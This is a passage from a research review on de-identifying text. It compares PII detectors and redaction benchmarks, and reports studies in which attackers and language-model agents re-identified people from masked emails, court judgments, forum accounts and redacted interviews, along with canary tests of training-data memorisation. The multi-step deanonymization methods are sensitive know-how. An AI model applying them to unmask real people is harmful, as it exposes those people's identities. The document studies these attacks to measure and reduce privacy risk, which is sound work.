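The densest row is plausible for a benchmark. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) introduces a synthetic Russian test, also called PII-Bench but unrelated to the one by Shen and colleagues, in which 79% of examples contain PII and identifiers make up 19.6% of all characters. By contrast, only 29% of the real veterinary notes contain any identifier.

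A high density of identifiers also raises document-level leakage, because each extra identifier in a file is another one the tool can miss. A dense benchmark can therefore overstate a tool's precision while making its output look less safe to release than it would be in practice.

Low precision can also increase exposure indirectly. In the sparsest log, almost three of every four masked words are harmless. Engineers who find their logs unreadable may make the detector less sensitive, which lowers its recall below the published figure.

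A company can use the formula to adjust a benchmark's precision to its own logs only if *r* and *f* stay the same, and they may not. Zafar and Nowaczyk found that Presidio tagged numbers such as "6574" and "79327" as dates, and system logs are full of numbers like these. The company would do better to label a sample of its own logs. This gives a good estimate of false alarms fairly quickly, but estimating recall takes much longer. If 0.2% of words are identifiers, somebody has to read about 50,000 words to find 100.

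## Hospital letters, court judgments and emails: detection, usefulness and attacks on the same text

A hospital can have a good estimate of its detector's recall and still not know what an outsider could do with the identifiers the detector missed. To find out, someone has to attack the masked text, and researchers usually run attacks, detection tests and usefulness tests on different texts. In *The Text Beside the Image*, Andreas Maier and colleagues ran all three on the same documents. Their results on emails are better evidence that detection scores can track exposure than anything in PII-Bench or the tests of Privacy Filter, which never check whether anyone can exploit a missed identifier.

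### Four collections in three versions

| Collection | Documents | Identifier mentions per document | Source of the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARDIO:DE, German hospital discharge letters | 400 | 78.3 | Identifiers the team inserted |
| TAB, European court judgments | 1,268 | 81.2 | Manual annotation for privacy |
| OntoNotes, news and other genres in English, Chinese and Arabic | 5,994 | 45.5 | Annotation for linguistics |
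| Enron emails | 58,636 | 12.2 | Message headers |

The real identifiers were removed from the hospital letters before publication, so the team inserted new ones. The Enron emails are real and became public during a federal investigation of the energy company. They are the only collection in which the same people naturally recur across documents.

Each document has a raw version and two masked versions, which differ only in whether they replace identifying details with surrogates or placeholders. Neither masked version replaces dates, even though dates make up 84.7% of the identifying tokens in the letters and, as the team acknowledges, can help to re-identify people.

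The fifteen detectors include Presidio, a tagger for German, two clinical tools and eight language models. The main results combine thirteen of them and mask a token if any one flags it. Maier and colleagues left out two language models that took ten to a hundred times as long per document without improving detection.

### The price of finding nearly every name

Person sensitivity is recall on people's names, counted over tokens. Specificity is the share of harmless tokens that the detectors leave alone.

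| Collection | Person sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| German letters | 0.9998 | 0.8686 |
| Court judgments | 0.9958 | 0.8504 |
| OntoNotes | 0.9352 | 0.9318 |
| Enron emails | 0.9906 | 0.6235 |

On Enron, the union found 99% of the name tokens but also altered 38% of the harmless ones, or roughly 90 in an average email of about 265 tokens. The true numbers of harmless tokens altered may be lower, because an answer key taken from headers could lack some names that appear only in the body of a message, and those names would be counted as harmless.

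A name remained in 1 of the 400 letters, 47 of the 1,268 judgments (3.7%) and 790 of the 5,994 OntoNotes documents (13.2%). But 9.5% of the letters still contained some identifier other than a date, affecting 13.3% of the patients.

Detection was weaker in Chinese and Arabic than in English. Person sensitivity on OntoNotes was 0.9913 for English, 0.9315 for Chinese and 0.8783 for Arabic, so the union missed Arabic name tokens about 14 times as often as English ones. Across all the types it was meant to replace, sensitivity was 0.9890 for English, 0.8680 for Chinese and 0.6137 for Arabic.

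### TAB and its two kinds of recall

The court judgments come from the Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB). Pilán and colleagues built it because most earlier collections covered only medical records or had already been stripped of their most revealing details. Twelve law students annotated judgments from the European Court of Human Rights, spending an average of 22 minutes on each. For one named person per judgment, they labelled each personal detail as a direct identifier, a quasi-identifier or safe to leave in the text.

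Only 4.4% of the 155,006 marked passages are direct identifiers, while 63.4% are quasi-identifiers. A tool that missed every direct identifier and caught every quasi-identifier would therefore have a combined recall of 93.6%. TAB avoids this by calculating recall separately for each kind:

recall = Σ(identifiers with every mention masked) / Σ(identifiers marked)

The sums run over all documents and all annotators, so an identifier that three annotators marked counts three times. This allows for reasonable disagreement about what to mask.

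Pilán and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an invented case. John Doe, a British researcher, brings case no. 12345/67 against the Kingdom of Sweden on 1 October 2021. Two annotators both mark the case number and Doe's name as direct identifiers. As quasi-identifiers, one marks "British" and the date, and the other marks "Kingdom of Sweden", the date and "researcher".

| Tool | What it masks | Direct recall | Quasi recall | Combined |
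|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Name, country, date | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/9 = 0.56 |
| Longformer, a model trained on TAB | Case number, name, date | 4/4 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 | 6/9 = 0.67 |

The combined scores are fairly close, but Presidio leaves a case number unmasked that directly identifies Doe. On the real test judgments, Longformer scored 1.000 on direct identifiers and 0.916 on quasi-identifiers. A general-purpose name recogniser scored 0.940 on direct identifiers, partly because it happened to mask long numbers of any kind.

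TAB also has a precision score that weights each masked word by how hard it is to predict from the rest of the text, so needlessly masking a rare medical term lowers the score more than masking "the".

Removing only direct identifiers or only quasi-identifiers seems to achieve little. In *Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2026) had a model rate how private the content of court judgments seemed, from 1 to 5. The average was 3.25 for the raw text, 2.91 without direct identifiers, 3.02 without quasi-identifiers and 1.39 without either. These ratings measure how private the text seems, not how likely it is to identify anyone. Masking 30% of words at random raised the average from 3.25 to 3.56.

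Maier and colleagues report a person sensitivity of 0.9958 for TAB, which is not equivalent to TAB's recall on either direct identifiers or quasi-identifiers. Names make up 62% of TAB's direct identifiers, so near-perfect detection of names doesn't show how well a system detects the codes, such as case numbers, that make up another 37%. Dates account for 49% of quasi-identifier mentions, so a release that keeps every date could mask at most 51% of those mentions.

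### Usefulness with surrogates and with placeholders

To test name recognition, the team ran one recogniser on the raw and masked letters and scored the agreement between the two sets of results from 0 to 1. Agreement was 0.611 with surrogates and 0.004 with placeholders.

Most of that difference comes from the scoring. If a letter mentions "Marta Keller from Alder Creek", the recogniser marks a person and a place. In the surrogate version it finds "Joan Whitlock" and "Marsh End" in the same positions, so agreement is perfect. In the placeholder version it doesn't treat [PERSON] and [TOWN] as names, so agreement is zero, even though the labels show what kind of detail was there. A simple rule that counted [PERSON] as a person would remove much of the disagreement.

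Placeholders did better than surrogates at a task that depends on the whole document. When a model assigned passages to the sections of a letter, it scored 0.749 on raw text, 0.711 with placeholders and 0.677 with surrogates, possibly because the detectors also flag harmless words, and a false name in a heading may mislead a model more than a label does.

Usefulness also depends heavily on how much harmless text the detectors mask. Name-recognition agreement on the judgments was 0.478 when any one of the fifteen detectors could trigger a replacement, and 0.898 when at least eight had to agree. On the Enron emails, the same change raised it from 0.330 to 0.754. Medication extraction from the letters hardly depends on names, and its score fell by about 0.02 when one detector was enough and by nothing measurable when eight had to agree. However, the model scored only 0.371 on the unmasked letters,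 so the gap between unmasked and masked text may be different for a better model.

Stricter rules also miss more identifiers. Among combinations of up to three detectors, the one that wrongly flagged harmless text in the letters least often, with a specificity of 0.9997, found only 52% of the identifiers.

### Linking emails to a person

The main attack uses the words around a name. If Keller's emails often mention card readers, vaccines and a clinic, an attacker with other texts about her can compare the vocabulary of those texts with the words around a surrogate whose real name is unknown. On Enron, the attacker ranked 3,697 candidates by similarity and succeeded if the right person came first. Random guessing would succeed 0.03% of the time.

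This attack succeeded for 71.98% of queries on the raw emails and 0.93% after replacement. An attacker who first trained on labelled examples of other people reached 3.94%, which is 146 times the chance rate, so masking did not remove the risk entirely.

Maier and colleagues then weakened detection by requiring detectors to agree, and repeated the untrained attack.

| Rule for masking a token | Person sensitivity | Successful linkage |
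|---|---|---|
| Any detector flags it | 0.9906 | 0.93% |
| At least two agree | 0.8310 | 5.09% |
| All agree | 0.0443 | 25.51% |
| No masking | 0 | 71.98% |

Linkage rose each time sensitivity fell, so a company that picked whichever of these settings had the best detection score would also have picked the one that best resisted the attack. This is valuable evidence because successful linkage is a separate outcome from missed names.

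In his own account of the study, Maier concludes that "the leak is the identifier you failed to find" and advises improving recall rather than devising cleverer replacements. The results fit that explanation, but missed identifiers may not be the only cause. Requiring two detectors to agree leaves more names in the text, but it also leaves more harmless words, and this attack works by comparing the surrounding words. The full union altered 38% of the harmless tokens on Enron, which probably disrupted the attack as well. The team could separate the two effects by restoring the harmless words in the union's output and rerunning the attack.

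Linkage is also far from proportional to the share of names missed. When all the detectors had to agree, they found only 4% of name tokens, yet linkage was 46 points lower than on raw text. Those few names may have been unusually revealing, or replacing other identifiers, such as organisations, may have lowered linkage. A company could not use its recall to calculate how many people an attacker would link.

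A second attack guesses that the most common surname in the masked text, such as "Whitlock", stands for the most common surname in the population. Using a public list of name frequencies, the attack matched no surrogate to its real name in any collection, however sensitive the detectors were. The only names it got right were ones the detectors had missed. The team had expected better detection to help this attack, since it would leave more surrogates to count.

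In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) also found more exposure where detection is weaker. They masked texts about invented people and had a language model try to identify the people. When the texts were masked with Presidio, the model succeeded for 48% of the English texts, 88% of the Spanish and 86% of the Chinese. They attribute the difference to Presidio's weaker language models outside English. They still argue that recall is a poor measure of risk, since a missed birth date narrows the search far more than a missed gender.

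The hospital letters add little evidence about linkage. Even on the raw letters, the attack succeeded for only 2.73% of queries, because 56.2% of the people appear in a single document and discharge letters use much the same words about everyone. After masking, the trained attacker linked about one of 138 queries (0.71%). Maier writes that masking clinical text "has become very safe" with enough detectors. The results on the letters support this for finding inserted names, but a test on these letters could hardly have revealed a linkage problem.

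### Ten candidate names

In a third attack, surrogates appeared to protect people better than placeholders. The language model gpt-oss-120B read a passage with one marked mention and picked a name from ten candidates, so random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The model was right 99.5% of the time on the raw judgments.

| Collection | Correct with surrogates | Correct with placeholders |
|---|---|---|
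| OntoNotes | 29.0% | 63.0% |
| Court judgments | 11.0% | 34.0% |
| German letters | 8.5% | 12.0% |

The team attributes this pattern to memorization. OntoNotes is widely copied and the judgments are public, but access to the letters is restricted. When a placeholder replaces a name in a familiar text, the model can still recall who appeared there, whereas a false name tends to lead it to someone else.

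The surrogate version would then contain the same clues as the placeholder version. An attacker who knows the scheme can replace each surrogate with [PERSON] and recover the placeholder version exactly. Just telling the model about the scheme raised its success on the court judgments from 11.0% to 16.5%.

Duong, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface*, produced a similar effect on purpose. In medical case descriptions, they replaced words that revealed a patient's sex with their opposites, such as "he" for "she". Their leakage score counts only increases in an attacking model's confidence in the right answer, and by that score the swap protected patients better than deleting the same words. But when they told the attacker about the swap, the average probability it gave to the right answer rose from 0.252 to 0.769. Reversing a keyed surrogate is much harder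 because it requires the secret key, but in both cases a false detail can lower an attack score without removing the information the attacker needs.

Surrogates have an advantage over labels when a detector misses something. A missed "Marta Keller" is obviously a real name on a page full of [PERSON] labels, but it is much harder to spot among false names.

Another choice is whether to give a person the same surrogate throughout. Stable surrogates let a researcher follow one patient through several letters, but they let an attacker do the same. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which presents a tool for masking clinical notes, points out that drawing a new random surrogate for every mention removes the link between notes. The surrogates in the Maier study were meant to be stable, but because people's names appeared in different forms, the surrogates changed between documents for 37.7% of people in the Enron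 emails and 5.0% in the letters. The names inserted in the letters are evidently much more consistent than real ones, which probably made them easier to detect.

### Familiar texts and untested attackers

The detectors may have had an advantage on the Enron emails if they memorized some of them in training. *Learnable Privacy Neurons Localization in Language Models* (2024) describes the emails as part of the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, tested models on 200 Enron email addresses that could not be guessed from the owner's name. DeepSeek-V3.1 reproduced 15.5% of them, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B reproduced 0.5%. The language models among the detectors are also far smaller than DeepSeek-V3.1, so memorization may have helped them only slightly.

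OntoNotes is a more direct concern because developers use it to train name recognisers, including one in spaCy, the library Presidio is built on. Some detectors may therefore have trained on the test documents. The court judgments have been online for years, and the results with ten candidates suggest that at least one language model has memorised some of them. Maier and colleagues did not test detection on private text that the models could not have seen, so recall on a company's own emails could be lower than 0.9906.

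The team also left out some simple attacks. TAB's annotators had to assume that the judgments were not public, because anyone can find the original by pasting an unmasked phrase into a search engine. Lison and Anderson (2025), in *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks*, indexed 13,759 judgments from the same court and found that 93% of the distinct eight-word phrases occur in only one of them. They could rewrite nearly all the revealing phrases, but software that compares meaning still usually ranked the original first. To prevent this, they had to remove about half the words.

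Access to the originals makes a similar difference to attackers who reason from the remaining content. Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Stronger Re-identification Attacks through Reasoning and Aggregation*, recovered about 6% of TAB's masked direct identifiers using general background documents and about 80% using the original judgments. Hospital letters are not online, so an outsider could not look up the originals, but an employee with access to the hospital's records could.

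## Identifying people from text after the identifiers are gone

In the Enron test, attackers linked far more emails to people when the detectors missed names. But a text can identify someone even when the detectors catch every identifier, because the remaining details may describe only one person.

### A message with nothing left to mask

Suppose Marta Keller writes to the support desk again, and its software masks everything on its list of identifiers:

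> Hi, [PERSON] here, [PHONE]. Since the fire at our kennels last spring I've been seeing patients in the old cheese dairy, and my card reader won't connect there. My father ran the practice for thirty years and never had this trouble.

Recall is 100% (2/2), and no direct identifier remains. But the message still contains three details about Keller's practice. If those details are independent, few practices would fit all three, according to the *k*-anonymity calculation.

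Suppose the country has 20,000 veterinary practices. If 1 in 1,000 had a fire last spring, that leaves 20. If 1 in 20 passed from parent to child, that leaves one. If 1 in 500 operates from a former dairy, the expected number falls to 0.002, so a practice that fits all three details is almost certainly Keller's. Her neighbours would recognise her immediately, but a stranger would need a source to check the details against, such as a local newspaper's report of the fire.

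A longer list of identifiers wouldn't help much, since nobody would think to include cheese dairies. Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026), in *Contrastive Privacy*, found a similar problem in 1,841 Enron emails that mention Ken Lay, the company's chairman. They checked whether masked emails were still closer in meaning to unmasked emails about Lay than to other masked emails. Some were with all four masking tools, even when the tools were set to mask everything they flagged. In the worst cases for three of the tools, the email still contained Lay's name. In the worst case for the fourth, Cloud DLP, the name was gone but identifying facts remained. The test measures similarity in meaning, so it doesn't show how often a reader would work out who the emails are about.

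### Matching records to people from three facts

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) carried out an attack of this kind on whole datasets in *A False Sense of Privacy*. They assumed the attacker had the sanitised dataset and already knew a few things about someone in it, from social media, public records or personal acquaintance. In the main experiments, the attacker knew three facts drawn at random from the person's original record. A language model reworded these facts, because an acquaintance would rarely know the exact phrasing of a medical note.

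The test has three steps.

1. A language model splits each record into single facts.
2. For each known fact, search software finds the sanitised record containing the fact closest to it in meaning. The record that comes up most often is the attacker's match.
3. A language model compares the matched record with the person's original record and rates how much of each original fact it still contains, on a three-point scale. The average, rescaled, is 0 if everything is still there and 1 if nothing is.

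The last step measures semantic leakage, which is information that survives sanitisation in any wording. If the original says a patient lost his job and the sanitised version says he is out of work, comparing words finds little overlap, but the information has leaked. The model's ratings of leakage correlated above 0.9 with those of three of the researchers on 580 facts.

One dataset, MedQA, contains patient descriptions from questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The other, WildChat, contains real conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows the results for MedQA. Leakage is 1 minus the score from the third step, and accuracy is how often a model answered the exam question correctly from the sanitised description.

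| Method | Records matched correctly | Leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanitisation | 92% | 85% | 69% |
| Microsoft's Azure PII tool | 79% | 74% | 67% |
| Rewriting and paraphrasing by GPT-4o | 70% | 67% | 67% |
| Three rounds of guessing and removing attributes | 54% | 47% | 62% |
| Synthetic records | – | 48% | 61% |
| Synthetic records with differential privacy (ε = 1024) | – | 10% | 42% |
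| Description deleted | – | – | 44% |

Azure's tool reduced leakage by only 11 percentage points, to 74%. Leakage was also 74% on WildChat, where the attacker matched 82% of records, compared with 97% for the raw text. Xin and colleagues conclude that commercial PII removal works only on the surface of a text.

The 74% is an average score for how much information survives, while the share of patients whose records the attacker found is 79%. Much of the surviving information is symptoms and test results, which researchers want to keep in a medical dataset. The patients are also exam cases, so the tool probably had few names to remove. Some of the leakage doesn't depend on the dataset, since the three known facts alone reveal about 20% of a MedQA record and 35% of a WildChat one. The correct matches are therefore stronger evidence than the 74% score that removing identifiers leaves people exposed.

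The paper also argues that word-based measures create the false sense of privacy in its title. On MedQA, Azure's tool scored 0.73 for privacy on a word-based measure and 0.26 on the meaning-based one. But the word-based measure also used a weaker method of matching records, and it gave unsanitised text 0.71. With a better search method, Azure's word-based score fell to 0.34 on MedQA and 0.26 on WildChat, close to or equal to the meaning-based scores. The criticism is better supported for paraphrased text, which still scored 0.66 on words and 0.33 on meaning.

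Differential privacy reduced leakage the most. It is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect the output, and a smaller ε means a stricter limit. Xin and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on the private records under this constraint, then used it to generate synthetic records. Even with a very loose limit of ε = 1024, leakage fell from 48% to 10%. But accuracy fell from 61% to 42%, slightly lower than when the model answering the question was given no description. GPT-4o's rating of the text's coherence fell from 3.48 to 2.23 out of 5.

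At ε = 1024 the formal guarantee is almost meaningless, because it lets one record change the probability of an output by a factor of about e^1024. The low leakage probably comes from the noise added in training, which made the generated records vague or contradictory. A stronger generator might lose less accuracy, so the loss of accuracy here reflects this one method more than differential privacy in general.

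### Finding the people behind online accounts

Xin's attacker chooses among records in one dataset. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can link an anonymous account to a real person, or two accounts to each other. Here recall is the share of people with a true match whom the attacker correctly finds, and precision is the share of the attacker's guesses that are right.

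Testing this on truly anonymous users would expose them, and nobody could confirm the answers. Lermen and colleagues therefore built three datasets with known answers. For the first, they found users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, and they removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. For the other two, they split each Reddit user's posts into two artificial accounts. One dataset split the posts by film community, and the other split them by date, leaving a year's gap between the two accounts.

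A language model summarises what each account reveals, software shortlists similar accounts, and a model picks the most likely match or returns none. The older method used for comparison adapts an attack that matched anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. At 90% precision, the language-model attacks reached up to 68% recall, while the best older method had recall near zero. The table uses the stricter standard of 99% precision.

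| Dataset | Candidates | Recall, language models | Recall, older method |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn to Hacker News | about 89,000 | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Reddit film communities | 9,781 | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit, before and after a year's gap | 10,000 | about 33% | near 0% |

The low figure for film communities is unsurprising, because the attacker saw only film reviews and the two halves of an account shared an average of 2.5 films. It still shows that the attack depends heavily on what people write about.

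In a separate test, agents with web search tried to name 338 Hacker News users from edited summaries of their posts. They named 226 correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The summaries could still include employers, universities and the names of people the user knew. A masking tool that removed organisations and all personal names would have given the agents less information.

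The agents also identified people from redacted text. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, after removing some details to protect them. Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 who discussed their past research. It named 11, and the team judged 9 of those to be correct, a precision of 82%. Nobody confirmed the identities with the scientists, so the true number is uncertain. Another researcher had earlier identified 6 scientists from 24 of the interviews by matching project descriptions to published papers. Like Keller's description of the fire, a scientist's description of a project contains no name but leads to a public document that does.

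### Which statements survive redaction

A text can also reveal confidential information without identifying anyone. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) test for this by checking which statements a reader can still infer after redaction. Their benchmark has 514 human-written texts: 342 Enron emails, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, and 36 student essays. It also has 187 policies on what to keep confidential, from instructors' names to business strategy.

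A language model and two human annotators listed 8,053 statements that a reader could infer from the texts, and marked which ones each policy makes sensitive. Some are only implicit. If the writer mentions attending a meeting at a company, for example, the list may include the statement that the writer works there. After redaction, GPT-4.1-mini judges whether each statement still follows from the text, which gives two scores:

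- Security = sensitive statements removed / all sensitive statements
- Utility = other statements preserved / all other statements

The table shows some of the results for masking and for rewriting, in which a model rephrases the text to remove sensitive content. The last column is the sum of the two scores, calculated from the published figures.

| Model and method | Security | Utility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
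| GPT-5, masking | 38.9% | 80.2% | 119.1 |
| GPT-5, one rewrite | 72.3% | 48.7% | 121.0 |
| GPT-5, two rewrites | 77.1% | 45.6% | 122.7 |
| GPT-5-mini, two rewrites | 80.9% | 37.6% | 118.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, one rewrite | 59.5% | 68.6% | 128.1 |

Masking removed 36% to 52% of sensitive statements across the eleven models. Rewriting removed many more, up to 80.9%, but at that level it kept only 37.6% of the harmless statements.

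If a tool removed statements at random, its security and utility scores would sum to about 100, because it would lose a point of utility for each point of security it gained. The sums for all the published combinations of model and method fall between 116 and 128. Rewriting therefore achieves this gain mostly by removing more of everything, rather than by distinguishing sensitive statements from harmless ones much more accurately.

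Some of the trade-off may be unavoidable, because statements overlap. In Jeon and colleagues' example, two of the ten statements about a property deal describe using a "forward commitment" to reduce the equity needed. If a policy covered only one of them, no redaction could remove that statement and keep the other.

The judge misses only 1.45% of true statements in the original texts and wrongly marks 2.62% of statements as inferable after their supporting evidence is removed. It may also have memorized the Enron emails during training and so mark a removed fact as still inferable, which would make the security score too low. A bigger limitation for privacy is that many sensitive statements concern business or government plans, so a security score of 40% doesn't mean that 60% of people remain identifiable.

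### Would this work on ordinary users?

Each of these attacks gives the attacker some advantages. Xin and colleagues give the attacker three true facts from the target record, and a match always exists. A coworker or former partner could easily know that much about someone, but a stranger usually wouldn't.

An attacker's success also depends on which facts they know. The first three facts in a MedQA record usually include the patient's age, sex and main complaint, while the last three tend to be things like test results. In records processed by the method that repeatedly guesses and removes attributes, an attacker who knew the first three facts matched 39% of records, and one who knew the last three matched 64%. The method targets eight attributes, including age and sex, so it protects best against someone who knows those.

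Recall falls slowly as the number of candidates grows. When Lermen and colleagues increased the pool of Hacker News accounts from 1,000 to 89,000, recall at 90% precision fell from 68.3% to 55.2%. They project about 45% for a million accounts, which extrapolates well beyond their data. Many attackers would have far fewer candidates to search. An employee at the repair firm that fixes Keller's card reader might have a list of a few hundred customers, only one of them a vet whose kennels burned down.

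The amount of text makes a larger difference. In the film communities, recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for people whose two accounts had one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more. The accounts in the year-gap test had hundreds of comments, whereas a support ticket has a few sentences. Most single tickets are probably much safer than these results suggest, but a provider that stores years of a person's chats under one account has something closer to a Reddit history.

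People who link their forum account to LinkedIn are also unlikely to be hiding. Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall may therefore be too high for ordinary users. They argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over, since a cautious attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often about other people. Even if that is right, precision falls when few of the people sought have a match, just as a detector's precision falls when identifiers are rare. They give this formula:

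precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*F* + (1 − π)*G*)

Here π is the share of people sought who have a match among the candidates. For those people, *T* is how often the attacker picks the right candidate, and *F* is how often the attacker picks a wrong one. *G* is how often the attacker names somebody when no match exists. Suppose *T* is 50% and *F* and *G* are both 5%.

| People sought who have a match | Precision |
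|---|---|
| 100% | 91% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |

An attacker can compensate for the rarity of matches by guessing only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimate that an attacker could reach about 9% recall at 90% precision even if only one person in 10,000 has a match.

The test was too small to support that estimate. To reach 90% precision under those conditions, the attacker could wrongly name only about one in a million people who have no match, and the test included only 5,000 such people. The attack must have named none of them at that threshold, but zero errors in 5,000 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 1 in 1,700, which would lower precision to about 1.5%. Large-scale searches for people who may not be in the data could therefore produce mostly false accusations, which would also harm people.

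Not every attack on real text succeeds. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models often identified people from Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. The evidence suggests that the risk is high for someone who has written a lot, or who has done something that a public source records, and much lower for someone who has written one routine message. If a tool masks every name, its recall on listed identifiers is the same for both people, despite this difference in risk.

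### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI has already given outsiders access to masked chats from ordinary users. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. They asked for 120 million chat logs, and OpenAI offered 20 million with personal and other private information removed, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the logs at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024 and left out business and education customers.

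OpenAI later resisted handing over the whole sample. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang (2025) ordered it to do so within seven days of finishing the de-identification. OpenAI (2025) noted in its objection that it also had to give the same logs to the plaintiffs in a related class action. A district judge upheld the orders on January 5, 2026, according to the National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026).

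In *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, OpenAI describes a process "intended to remove or mask PII and other private information", along with controls to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats. It doesn't list the types of detail it masked, give an error rate or mention any attempt to re-identify users.

Ten days after the orders were upheld, Judge Wang objected that OpenAI had redacted too much. Wang called the amount "frankly mindboggling" and told the company to redo the work quickly with fewer redactions (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026, *Volume of redactions in ChatGPT discovery logs ‘mindboggling,’ US judge says*). In July the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). They also wanted to bar the company from using the sample as evidence because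 they considered it unreliable (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). OpenAI denies the accusations.

The trade-off in RedacBench has real consequences here. The publishers needed enough of each conversation to recognise their articles, and heavy masking made that harder. Lighter masking makes the logs more useful as evidence but probably leaves more details like Keller's kennel fire. If only one in 1,000 of the 20 million conversations still identified its author, 20,000 conversations would be identifiable.

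The publishers' lawyers have little reason to look for those authors, and the access controls make it harder for them to copy what they find. A leak would be much more dangerous, because the controls would no longer apply and anyone could run the kinds of search that Lermen and colleagues tested. In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

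## Identifiers memorised in training: tests with planted records

Suppose the payment company trained its support assistant on two years of unmasked tickets, including Marta Keller's, and installed a masking tool afterwards. The tool could remove every identifier from new prompts, but the assistant may already have memorised Keller's number, 555-0142. Anyone who wants the number can leave the tool switched off and ask the assistant for it using Keller's name.

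In training, a model learns to give a higher probability to each next token of the training text. Most of what it learns is general, for example that a phone number often follows "call me on". Memorisation means that it also learns details of particular records, such as the digits that follow Keller's name.

Memorisation can also affect a model's legal status. *Leverage Unlearning to Sanitize LLMs* (Boutet and Magnana, 2025) summarises a European Data Protection Board opinion that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that it reproduces those data is insignificant, whatever means someone might reasonably use to extract them.

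Memorisation is hard to measure with real data because a company may not know which records are most at risk, and a model's correct answer may be a guess or come from another source. Researchers therefore plant canaries in the training data, invented records that each contain a made-up secret. The secret exists nowhere else, so a model that gives it a much higher probability than similar alternatives probably learned it from the planted record.

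### A hundred invented medicines

*Exploring the Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2026) uses canaries to compare ways of protecting medical records that a model trains on. The team generated 5,000 records of fictional patients and added 100 canaries. Each canary described a fabricated patient whose medication list ended with an invented medicine, such as "Mabsartinib". The canaries were split into five groups of 20, which appeared 1, 4, 16, 32 and 64 times respectively. The team then fine-tuned (further trained) two existing models on the records.

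To test a model, they gave it a canary record up to the coined medicine. They then ranked the true name against 6,300 other coined names by the probability that the model gave each one. If the true name has rank *r*, its exposure in bits is

exposure = log₂(6,301) − log₂(*r*)

A name ranked first scores 12.62 − 0 = 12.62 bits, the maximum. A name ranked 100th scores 12.62 − 6.64 = 5.98 bits. Halving the rank adds one bit. Random ranks average about 1.44 bits, so a score near that level is not evidence of memorisation.

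The table gives the mean exposure of the 100 medicines and the share that came first.

| Protection | Qwen3.5-4B, exposure | Qwen3.5-4B, first place | gpt-oss-20b, exposure | gpt-oss-20b, first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on the records | 1.49 | 0% | 1.39 | 0% |
| None (direct training) | 12.22 | 86% | 10.98 | 73% |
| PII scrubbing | 12.16 | 87% | 10.76 | 68% |
| Paraphrasing by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 | 12% | 4.46 | 4% |
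| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 | 5% | 1.71 | 1% |
| Differential privacy (ε = 8) | 1.74 | 0% | 1.56 | 0% |

Scrubbing the records with OpenAI's Privacy Filter made almost no difference, but the secret was a medicine, and none of the filter's eight labels covers medicines or diagnoses. In one record that Zhao and colleagues print, the filter replaced the patient's name, address and social security number but left the medicine, as its design implies. It also missed the date of birth, which one of its labels does cover.

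The exposure scores cover only medicines, so the result is not evidence that scrubbing fails to stop models from memorising names or phone numbers. It does show that a detector could find everything on its list and the model could still memorise a sensitive fact that the list leaves out. Boutet and Magnana found a similar pattern with hospital discharge summaries. When they replaced direct identifiers with "X" before fine-tuning, their models learned fewer identifiers but still picked up indirect ones. They counted a listed term whenever a model predicted it, even in the wrong place, so some of these cases could be guesses.

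Exposure only compares names with one another, so it doesn't give the chance that a model will produce one. After direct training, Qwen3.5-4B completed the record with the right medicine 16% of the time if the record had appeared once, and 99% if it had appeared 64 times. Scrubbing lowered these figures only to 7% and 94%. For gpt-oss-20b, the corresponding figures after direct training were about one in 37,000 and 69%.

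These probabilities also help with a weakness in the exposure scores. The 6,300 alternatives exclude the other 99 planted names, so a model that had learned all 100 names as words, without learning which patient took which medicine, could still rank the right one first. But such a model could not give 20 different names an average probability above 5%. Qwen3.5-4B averaged 94%, so it must have linked the medicines to the rest of their records. An attacker would already need to know much of a patient's record to exploit this link in the same way.

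Privacy-aware rewriting worked much better because it usually removed the medicine. GPT-5.5 was told to replace any detail rare enough to help identify the patient with a plausible fictional one, and in one example it changed Mabsartinib to imatinib, a real cancer drug. An invented name is easy to recognise as rare, so a real but uncommon medicine might be left in more often. Rewriting can also change medical facts. In another record, it replaced a history of heart bypass surgery with a different procedure.

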